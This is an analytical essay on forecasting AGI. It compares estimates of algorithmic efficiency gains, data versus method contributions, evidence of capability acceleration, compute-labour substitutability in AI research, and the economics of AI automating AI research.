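Like Hernandez and Brown, most researchers measure efficiency by comparing the compute needed to reach the same performance at different dates. Suppose one developer needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score in March 2023, and another needed 10²³ in March 2025. The compute needed fell tenfold in two years, or √10 ≈ 3.2-fold a year. It halved every 2 × ln 2 / ln 10 ≈ 0.6 years, or about seven months.

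Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that how much algorithms seem to matter depends on the score chosen for the comparison. If an early model can reach the score with a little extra compute, better algorithms seem to matter little. They seem to explain almost everything when the score is so hard that an early model might need an impossible amount of compute. Comparing only two models is also risky. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. Treating that fivefold gain as a monthly rate would imply an implausible 244-million-fold gain (5¹²) in a year.

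Using many models reduces this problem. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) started from the scaling law that Hoffmann's group fitted. They assumed that better methods made each parameter and each token count for more every year, at a constant exponential rate. They fitted this rate to about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, using the models' errors in predicting text from Wikipedia and an older collection, the Penn Treebank. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, an almost threefold reduction each year, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months for the halving time. The estimate covers only pretraining.

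The 2024 estimate is the source of the threefold rate in many forecasts, but it wrongly assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models and estimated that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft 60 times as efficiently. Parker Whitfill has argued that ignoring such differences could bias the 2024 estimate in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

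Mertens and colleagues used a method that allows for differences between developers, so their result is a partial check on the threefold figure. They found a 7.5-fold gain in efficiency between early 2023 and late 2024. The midpoints of the two periods they compared are about 1.6 years apart, so the annual gain was 7.5^(1 / 1.6) ≈ 3.5-fold, which is close to the threefold figure.

### Sixfold, or sixtyfold?

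No single benchmark is useful for long, because models soon get nearly everything right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale. They gave each model a capability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores using:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

Here *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *α* determines how steeply scores rise on a particular benchmark. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. To separate better methods from extra compute, they then used:

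*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

*F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is how good the methods are. The estimate of *k*, which averages 0.168, comes from families of Llama models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. To get the same yearly improvement from compute alone, ln *F* would have to rise by 0.297 / 0.168 ≈ 1.77, which means multiplying compute by e^1.77 ≈ 6.

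Small changes in *k* have a large effect because it is in the exponent. With *b* rising by 0.297 a year, a *k* of 0.20 gives a rate of 4.4-fold a year, and a *k* of 0.12 gives 12-fold. The three Llama families cover roughly this range of *k*. After also allowing for the uncertainty in *b*, the researchers could only narrow the rate to between 1-fold (no progress) and 50-fold a year. They had no explanation for the low *k* in the Llama 3.1 family, which produced the highest estimates.

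Aaron Scher's estimate of 16-fold to 60-fold a year, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), instead measures how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing ability. For each of several score levels on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, he found the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier model and fitted a line through them. The median rate was 16-fold a year and the weighted average almost 60-fold, but rates for individual levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold.

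Catching up is easier than leading because a follower already knows that the goal is possible and can train a small model on a larger model's output, which is called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied and took 3% as much compute to train. That figure excludes the compute used to train the original, so whoever goes first can't make the same saving. Mertens and colleagues found a similar difference in their data. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, but 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier came from using more compute.

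A commenter on MIRI's post suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. Scher removed both, which left the median at 16-fold and reduced the average to 44-fold. The commenter conceded the point but still thought the estimate too high, partly because newer models are more closely trained for benchmarks and use more compute to answer each question. Asked about one score, the commenter predicted that the compute required to reach it would fall 13-fold over the next year, which Scher also thought likely.

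Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply halving times of six to eight months: the 2024 study of text prediction, a guess by Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, and an estimate based on the falling price of using open models. They measure different things, so their agreement only weakly supports any of them.

In a post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led both studies under his name, now estimates algorithmic progress at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between 2-fold and 50-fold. He includes the later stages of training, which his 2024 study left out, but admits there is too little public data to measure them properly.

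### Where the gains come from

Ho also doubts such high rates because GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 don't differ enough in design to account for them. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2, so 10-fold annual progress would make it about a million times as efficient.

Better data may explain much of the difference. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that it accounts for most of the gains, though he thinks real algorithmic advances have recently begun to contribute more. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by taking a published training method and a public dataset from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, then training small models on different combinations. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. The newest method with the newest data was about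 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, a gain of 1.57-fold a year. This is well below the 44-fold total gain that multiplying the two separate gains would give.

Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, millions of times less than a leading model's training run, and careful filtering probably helps small models most. They also point out that many design changes are meant to keep very large training runs from failing, a benefit that small experiments can't measure. Still, most of the datasets they compared are different selections from the same archive of web pages, and selecting more carefully from a fixed archive can improve the training data only up to a limit.

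Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the inventions behind the trend. They removed improvements from a modern language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most changes gave less than a twofold gain, and here too the combined gain (7.9-fold) was smaller than the product of the separate gains (21.7-fold). Extrapolating to the scale of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The transformer and the better balance of parameters and text that Hoffmann's group found made up 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale, and both help more in larger training runs.

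We can compare these rates by using the formula from the section on forecasting models to calculate how long effective compute would take to rise 300,000-fold if physical compute quadrupled each year.

| Estimate | What the researchers compared | Gain per year | Years for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 6.9 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known inventions, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | 5.9 |
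| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 3-fold | 5.1 |
| Mertens and colleagues | One broad test, 2023–2024 | 3.5-fold | 4.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Leading models on 38 benchmarks | 6-fold | 4.0 |
| MIRI, median | Cheapest models to match an earlier score | 16-fold | 3.0 |
| MIRI, weighted average | Cheapest models to match an earlier score | 60-fold | 2.3 |

The MIRI rates don't belong in this formula, because a forecast of AGI is about reaching a new level of ability. The table includes them to show how large an error using them would cause. A forecaster who used the 60-fold rate would conclude that by mid-2025 developers had already made a second leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Without the two MIRI rows, the estimates differ by less than three years, even though the fastest remaining rate is nearly four times the slowest.

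### What it takes to keep the gains coming

A past rate of improvement is weak evidence of the future rate unless the effort that produced it continues. AI companies have hired many more researchers and given them far more compute for experiments. If efficiency improved at a constant rate while this effort multiplied, each improvement took more work than the last.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, describes this with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

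d*A* / d*t* = *δR*^*λ* *A*^(1 − *β*)

*A* is the level of AI technology, *R* is research effort, and *δ* is a constant. If *λ* is below 1, researchers partly duplicate each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. If *β* is above 0, ideas get harder to find as technology advances. Tadepalli combines these effects into a single return on research, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. His central estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

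If the return is exactly 1, there is no duplication, and efficiency has been tripling every year, then cumulative research must have been tripling too. If companies then kept their research effort at its current level, efficiency would grow 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. After five years, it would have grown 6.5-fold instead of 243-fold, even though researchers had neither run out of ideas nor stopped working.

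There is good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli mentions removing duplicate text from training data and correcting the balance between parameters and text, both of which brought large gains that developers can't get again. Older branches of computing also slowed down. Sherry and Thompson (2021) report in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* that researchers discovered 23 new families of algorithms in the 1970s and improved 34% of those they already had. Both figures fell in later decades, either because some algorithms were already as good as they could be or because researchers had found the easy improvements. Better algorithms alone made programs for mixed-integer linear programming, a difficult kind of planning problem, about 50 times faster between 2001 and 2020, which is a gain of only 23% a year.

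AI hasn't visibly slowed in this way. Ho notes that capabilities improved over the year before his post without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better methods and data accounted for much of the improvement. It is therefore reasonable to assume threefold annual gains when forecasting AGI in the next two or three years.

A forecast that depends on the same rate continuing until the end of 2035 is much harder to support. Efficiency would have to grow almost 20,000-fold in nine years. With a return of 1, research effort would have to grow by the same factor, and even with a return of 2.52, the top of Tadepalli's interval, it would have to grow 50-fold. A company with 2,000 researchers would need the equivalent of about 40 million at a return of 1, or 100,000 at 2.52. The forecaster is probably counting on AI to do most of this research, and should state that assumption.

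### The case that something is missing

None of these measurements settles whether present methods lead to AGI, because they cover only abilities that some model already has.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks and is the best-known critic of relying on language models. He argues that text contains too little of what people know about the world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. Children learn from this how objects move and respond when pushed. LeCun wants AI to learn similarly, by building an internal model of its surroundings and using it to predict the results of its actions and plan.

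He also argues that a system that writes one token at a time is bound to go wrong in long answers. If each token has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays on course is (1 − *e*)^*n*. With *e* at 0.1%, a model would stay on course for 1,000 tokens 37% of the time, but for 10,000 tokens less than once in 20,000 attempts.

Other sceptics think language models are a good start but lack abilities that AGI would need, such as continual learning. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training, so although it can use notes from earlier conversations, it doesn't build up skill as an employee does over six months in a job. Developers could keep training it on each day's work, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

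Data efficiency is another, because a language model needs much more text than a person does. In *The sample efficiency black hole* (Patel, 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that developers have made much progress in getting models to learn from fewer examples, and thinks they have mainly given them broader and better data. His later experiment with Han is consistent with this, though it measured savings in compute rather than in examples.

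Sceptics also doubt how well models generalise to situations unlike those in their training. These weaknesses are connected, because a system that learned a new job from a few examples would need less training in advance, and one that kept learning could fill gaps in its training as it found them.

### Limits that fell

People, including LeCun, have often been wrong about what language models would never do. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he argued that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because no text explains this. By the following year, OpenAI's models could answer such questions. This is a reason not to assume that the abilities models lack now will stay out of reach. It doesn't refute LeCun's broader argument, because describing what happens to an object is much easier than controlling a robot that has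 to pick it up.

His calculation about errors has a similar weakness, since it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, often detect an error and try again. If a model corrected nine out of ten mistakes, *e* would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, and its chance of completing 10,000 tokens without an uncorrected error would rise to 37%. Errors would still accumulate, but ten times more slowly.

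Reasoning models are the strongest recent example of a new method arriving when progress seemed to need one. Reinforcement learning had long faced the exploration problem, in which a model that never succeeds at a task gets no reward to learn from. Millidge explains that this stopped being an obstacle once language models were good enough to succeed some of the time. Ho estimates that early reasoning models gained about as much on difficult science and mathematics questions as they would have from ten times the training compute. If efficiency triples each year, that is about two years of ordinary progress. Some of the gain came from the extra compute that reasoning models use at inference.

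Simple forecasts did not account for this change. When Ho, Denain and colleagues used the trend in capabilities up to the beginning of September 2024 to forecast the following year's progress, their forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record on their scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

### Epoch's study of acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* examined whether this was a lasting change, using four measures of capability. For each measure, it tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that goes to infinity on a certain date. It fitted each curve to the earlier results, compared the curve's predictions with the next six months of data, then added another result and repeated the test. This favours curves that would have forecast well over those that merely fit the past.

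| Measure | What it covers | Did progress speed up? |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Scores on many benchmarks | Yes |
| METR's time horizon | Length of tasks, mostly in software | Yes |
| Mathematics index | Several sets of mathematics problems | Yes |
| WeirdML V2 index | Unusual machine-learning tasks, with five attempts and no outside tools | No |

On the first three, separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so the study is good evidence that progress sped up but doesn't establish how fast it is now.

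WeirdML could be the exception because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions. It also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration would be hard to detect. The other three measures mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The results therefore fit both the sceptics' view of generalisation and the optimists' view of progress. Reasoning training clearly helped where developers applied it, but there is much less evidence that it helped elsewhere.

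The exact cause is also uncertain. Developers began using more reinforcement learning and more inference compute at about the time they introduced reasoning models, so the study can't separate the effect of the new method from the effect of the added compute. The date of the acceleration is unclear too. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration on the Epoch Capabilities Index to April 2024, several months before OpenAI released o1, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons to October. Ho, Denain and colleagues also found a break in the spring of 2024, but their method reported an acceleration 38% of the time when they ran it on simulated data that had none.

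Optimists can cite this episode because a new method arrived just as larger pretraining runs were bringing less improvement. Sceptics can answer that pretraining alone evidently wasn't enough, and that continual learning may need another invention of the same size. The episode does show that progress doesn't have to slow down when an existing method reaches its limits.

### Why ideas are the hardest input to test

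Analysts can't count the ideas that researchers haven't had in the way they can count chips, look up how long a power station takes to build or estimate how much text is on the web. The number of researchers and the compute they use for experiments measure effort, but the same effort can produce a transformer or nothing important. Gundlach and colleagues found that progress came in rare large steps with long periods of small refinements between them. A smooth trend line can therefore describe average progress over ten years reasonably well but predict progress over any two years poorly. Outsiders also might not know if somebody had found the missing idea, because companies keep some of their methods secret.

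A simple calculation shows how much depends on assumptions that nobody can check. Suppose major new methods arrive at random, on average once every seven years, which is the time between the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. Suppose also that each one solves a problem standing in the way of AGI. If *m* is the number expected in a given period, the chance of getting none is e^(−*m*), and the chance of exactly one is *m*e^(−*m*). Counting from the end of 2026, this gives:

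| New methods that AGI needs | Chance that all arrive by the end of 2030 | By the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| One | 44% | 72% |
| Two | 11% | 37% |
| Three | 2% | 14% |

These figures aren't forecasts, because the seven-year pace comes from a single interval between two events, and a major new method might do nothing for continual learning. If a larger research workforce doubled the pace, the chance of two such methods arriving by 2035 would rise from 37% to 73%. The result depends even more on how many new methods are needed, and informed people disagree about whether any are.

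An analyst using the triad can still state what a forecast assumes about new methods. An AGI forecast for 2028 leaves little time to invent a method and train a leading model with it, so it nearly requires that methods already in use or in development are enough. For a later forecast, the analyst can ask which problems the forecaster expects researchers to solve and what progress would look like. If one of those problems is continual learning, for instance, a model should get measurably better at a job over several months of doing it, without its developer collecting new training data for that job. Until someone demonstrates this, the analyst should mark the assumption as untested rather than the forecast as failed.

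## Testing whether one input can make up for another

The tests so far treat compute, data and algorithms separately, but the three depend on one another. Developers use compute to make synthetic data, for example, and the formula for effective compute holds only if algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute. A chip shortage would slow progress more than the compute test alone suggests if researchers need more compute to find better algorithms, and less if additional researchers could make up for the missing chips. An analyst therefore has to find out how well more of one input can make up for less of another.

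### Substitutes and complements

Two inputs are substitutes if one can replace the other, as gas can replace coal in generating electricity. They are complements if more of one is of little use without the other. A bakery with one oven doesn't bake ten times as much bread when it hires ten times as many bakers. Economists describe both cases with the constant-elasticity production function. Applied to AI research, it is:

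*F* = (*γK*^((*σ* − 1) / *σ*) + (1 − *γ*)*L*^((*σ* − 1) / *σ*))^(*σ* / (*σ* − 1))

*F* is effective research effort, *K* is the compute available for experiments, and *L* is research labour by people or AI. *γ* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The important number is *σ*, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour. They are substitutes if *σ* is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. If *σ* is 1, the formula becomes *K*^*γ* × *L*^(1 − *γ*), and if it is 0, research needs compute and labour in fixed proportions.

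Suppose *K* and *L* both start at 1 and *γ* is 0.5, so *F* is also 1. Research labour then rises tenfold while compute stays fixed. If *σ* is 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 2:

*F* = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3

If *σ* is 0.5, both exponents are −1:

*F* = 1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / 10) ≈ 1.8

| Increase in labour, with compute fixed | Substitutes (*σ* = 2) | In between (*σ* = 1) | Complements (*σ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
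| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 1,000-fold | 266 | 32 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 |

If labour and compute are complements, the first tenfold increase in labour brings most of the gain that any increase in labour could. The maximum gain is smaller if compute matters more. With *γ* at 0.7, adding labour could never raise research effort by more than 43%.

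In the previous section's example, research effort had to triple each year for efficiency to keep tripling. If AI increased research labour tenfold every year and compute didn't grow, effort would rise fast enough with *σ* at 2, and just fast enough with *σ* at 1. With *σ* at 0.5, effort would fall short in the first year.

### What AI companies' spending implies

The main attempt to measure *σ* for AI research is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025). Whitfill and Wu reasoned that when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company minimizing its costs will use more compute per employee, by an amount that depends on *σ*. If wages double relative to the price of compute, compute per employee rises by a factor of 2^*σ*, which is 4 if *σ* is 2 but only about 1.4 if *σ* is 0.5.

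The data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts came from the business database PitchBook. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from job adverts and salary websites. The price of compute was the rental price of the chips each company was probably using.

Whitfill and Wu first estimated *σ* at 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. But this estimate doesn't account for the growing size of leading models. A test on a small model may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger, so an informative experiment may need more compute every year. They therefore made a second estimate, replacing research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could support. If the compute for a leading training run quadruples and research compute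 only doubles, a company can run half as many of these experiments. The second estimate of *σ* was −0.10. In theory *σ* can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which experiments and labour would be perfect complements.

The two versions disagree because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. This looks like substitution if they were buying more compute because it was cheaper, and like complementarity if they were paying more for experiments they couldn't do without.

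The first version uses better data, but allowing for the size of training runs reversed the estimate, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. The second version also has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch later estimated that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute that year. An error of the same size everywhere wouldn't affect *σ*, but a ratio that changed over time would. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their assumption amounts to holding the number of frontier experiments constant.

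Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different years, companies and price calculations. Estimates from the second version stayed close to zero or below it. Those from the first ranged from 0.89 to 2.77, and the lowest came from calculating compute prices differently. They call the results qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, though not by a clear margin, while their main estimate is above 1.

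They don't choose between the versions. They conclude that an intelligence explosion without additional chips is plausible if *σ* is above 1 and implausible if it is below 1. With *σ* below 1, an explosion would require progress that accelerates even with a fixed number of human researchers, which they see little reason to expect.

A forecast of AGI usually doesn't depend on an explosion, and may depend only on AI labour continuing to improve algorithms after growth in compute slows. But if *σ* is below 1 and compute is fixed, research effort soon stops growing, and progress slows as calculated in the previous section for constant effort.

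*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more direct test, in which AI companies would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. As a cheaper alternative, it suggests asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Doubling is probably too small a change to ask about. In the production function, doubling labour with compute fixed raises research effort by 46% if *σ* is 2 and by 33% if it is 0.5, and few managers could guess that precisely. A tenfold increase would make the two cases much easier to tell apart.

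### Gains that appear only at large scale

Near-frontier experiments matter less if researchers can find improvements on small models and trust them to work on large ones. Gundlach and colleagues found that this often works for minor improvements but not for the most important one, the transformer. They compared it with the LSTM, an older type of network that processes text one token at a time. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extrapolating to the compute that notable models used in 2023, they estimate a 352-fold reduction in the compute needed, even with the poor balance of parameters and training text that developers used at first.

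For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate that all the innovations since 2012 that they examined may have cut the compute needed by only about 20-fold. Moore's law alone would have brought a 32-fold gain over ten years. Large developers therefore got far more from the same ideas than small ones. A researcher with little compute might also overlook an important idea, because it would help little, or even hurt, in a small test.

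A measured rate of algorithmic progress can depend on the baseline and on how fast compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of models that share one modern design and differ only in using more compute every year. The series gets 63% more efficient each year when measured against LSTMs, but it doesn't improve when measured against ordinary transformers, because the design never changes. The 63% comes entirely from compute growing about fourfold a year. If compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same power law relating efficiency gains to compute would give about 15%.

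Genewein and colleagues, by contrast, attribute most efficiency gains to many small changes that add up. They multiply the growth in hardware performance (1.5-fold a year), investment (2.5-fold) and algorithmic efficiency (3-fold) to get an overall growth rate, which they round down to tenfold a year. That calculation is reliable for a future with slower investment only if algorithms would improve just as fast with fewer chips. Gundlach and colleagues' tests are evidence against attributing most of the gains to small changes. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, and their 352-fold estimate depends on extrapolating the LSTM's curve far beyond the sizes they trained. The estimate would fall if researchers found better settings for large LSTMs, which few have looked for.

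Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, had already sorted innovations into compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help at any scale. From published results, they estimated that two compute-dependent innovations greatly reduced the compute needed: the transformer by 20- to 50-fold, and mixture of experts, which uses only part of a network for each token, by 7- to 11-fold. The compute-independent methods saved less. Rotary embeddings, which represent the order of words, and layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, each reduced the compute needed by about 1.7-fold.

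They then tested several methods on two small models. In this table, a value above 1 means the method saved compute, and a value below 1 means it wasted compute.

| Method | Classed as | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | Dependent | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | Dependent | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | Independent | 1.84 | 1.42 |
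| Rotary embeddings | Independent | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus a faster attention program | Independent | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods, which shorten the calculations by which a transformer relates words to one another, did badly in the smaller model and almost broke even on training compute in the larger one. This fits the idea that they need scale, although neither saved compute at either size. The supposedly independent methods fit the classification less well, because their combined benefit fell by almost half when the model doubled in size. Sanderson and colleagues stopped all the runs early to save money, so short training could explain these results. Still, the experiment is only weak support for their claim that independent methods would keep large models improving if compute stopped growing.

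A catalogue of past innovations provides further evidence that progress is possible with little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute researchers used to develop 36 innovations found in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible under a cap of eight H100s, or under a cap on total compute equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2. For the innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount required doubled each year.

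This is slower than the roughly fourfold annual growth of leading training runs. After three years, such an innovation would need eight times as much compute, while a leading run would need 64 times as much. Experiments therefore don't seem to grow in proportion to training runs, although Whitfill and Wu's second version assumes they do. But Barnett's result counts every innovation equally, and the half that required more compute may have brought most of the benefit.

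Cunningham and colleagues raise another objection to predicting the future from this history. Developers may have found so many methods that suit large models because they expected to have more compute every year. A developer with a fixed supply of chips would have reason to look for different methods, and there may be good ones that nobody has tried to find.

Suppose compute has been quadrupling and efficiency tripling each year, and a forecast needs another thousandfold rise in effective compute. At those rates, the rise would take 2.8 years. Now suppose compute growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, and the part of algorithmic progress that depends on compute slows by the same proportion on a logarithmic scale.

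| Algorithmic progress that depends on compute growth | Efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Years for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 4.6 |
| Half | 2.0-fold | 3.0-fold | 6.2 |
| All | 1.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 9.5 |

The compute test alone would have shown a delay of less than two years, but under full dependence the delay is almost seven years. Existing evidence doesn't justify choosing a row, so an analyst should calculate the date for both extremes and report the gap.

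### AI that does AI research

Many forecasters expect AI to get round these limits by doing the research itself. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer's existing compute could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands such companies now employ. The paper's contributors include employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

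That is roughly a thousandfold increase in research labour. In the first table of this section, such an increase multiplies research effort by 266 if labour and compute are substitutes, but only by two if they are complements. Chips that are running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time, so the extra labour also leaves less compute for experiments.

Cunningham and colleagues set out when such a process would sustain itself. Their basic model is a loop with three links. Research effort improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research effort. They measure the strength of each link as an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The loop sustains an acceleration, with no growth in staff or chips, if:

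(return on research) × (effect of capability on research effort) × (effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use a value of 1 for the first link, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both been growing about threefold a year. For the third, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index. Past models scored about 6.5 points higher on it for each increase of 1 in the logarithm of training compute, and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The second link must then be stronger than 1 / 6.5 ≈ 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

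One estimate of the productivity gain per point compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. By 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is ln 4 / 16 ≈ 0.09 per point, or 9%. On this estimate, the feedback loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which would have required productivity to rise nearly twelvefold over the same 16 points.

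If researchers double algorithmic efficiency, AI gains about 4.5 points. Each point raises research effort by 9%, so the total increase is just under 50%. But the next doubling of efficiency requires twice the effort, so without more people or chips, each round of the loop would bring a smaller gain than the one before.

The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If research inputs still grow threefold a year, the previous section's estimates give quite different thresholds.

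| Algorithmic progress per year | Return on research | Threshold per point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold (Gundlach and colleagues) | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold (used by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.0 | 0.15 |
| 10-fold (Ho's estimate for all stages of training) | 2.1 | 0.07 |

With tenfold progress, a fourfold productivity gain would already be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to 2-fold. A twofold gain is only 0.04 per point, below every threshold in the table. Research also speeds up by less than engineers do, because it uses compute as well as labour.

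They also expect the second link to get stronger. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity a great deal, whereas the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 barely changed it. A calculation that averages over the past two years could therefore miss a loop that has recently become self-sustaining or is about to.

### Where the loop could break

Even a strong loop may weaken as it speeds up, because some inputs won't grow with it. Cunningham and colleagues list five possible bottlenecks.

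| Bottleneck | How it could slow the loop |
|---|---|
| Human labour | AI does some research tasks but not others, such as judging which ideas are worth pursuing |
| Compute for experiments | AI researchers have more ideas than they can test |
| Compute for inference | Developers can't run enough AI researchers |
| Data | Better algorithms don't make AI more capable without good material to learn from |
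| Compute for training | New algorithms bring their full benefit only in larger training runs |

Chan and colleagues add that training time is also a limit. A leading training run can take three months or more, so a developer that trained every model from scratch, one after another, could produce only about four generations a year, however many researchers it had. It could partly avoid this limit by repeatedly training the same model further.

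Tadepalli examined the first of these bottlenecks by treating AI research as a large number of tasks that are complements, with a *σ* of 0.61. If AI can do a share *α* of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. Even with unlimited AI labour, research capacity can then rise at most by a factor of:

(1 − *α*)^(−1 / (1 − *σ*))

If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370-fold, but only tenfold with a *σ* of 0. A few tasks that AI can't do are therefore a severe limit only if other work can hardly make up for them.

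In Tadepalli's simulations, progress accelerated without any growth in staff or compute in 49% of runs. He warns that 49% isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, since it reflects the ranges he chose for uncertain numbers. In another 37% of runs, AI took over tasks quickly enough, but the cost of running it didn't fall fast enough. In only 7%, the cost fell fast enough but AI took over tasks too slowly. His model leaves out compute for training and experiments, so it can't be used to determine whether a chip shortage would stop the acceleration.

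The loop could also speed up for a while and then slow down. Suppose training has two parts that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that part ten times as efficient makes training as a whole 1.8 times as efficient, and even if that part needed no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most with work where it can check its results quickly and cheaply, such as making a program run faster, and least with new model designs.

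An experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues also describe, is consistent with this. AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. They found the first improvements more cheaply than people did, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The result comes from a single agent run on one well-studied problem, so it may not apply to open-ended research.

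A loop that keeps going might still not lead to AGI, because it needs only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. Software and mathematics could advance very quickly while AI remained poor at work that has few examples and no fast way to score the results. That may not matter for a forecast of an automated AI researcher, but a forecaster who also predicts AI that can do most human jobs must explain how the narrow abilities would carry over to those jobs.

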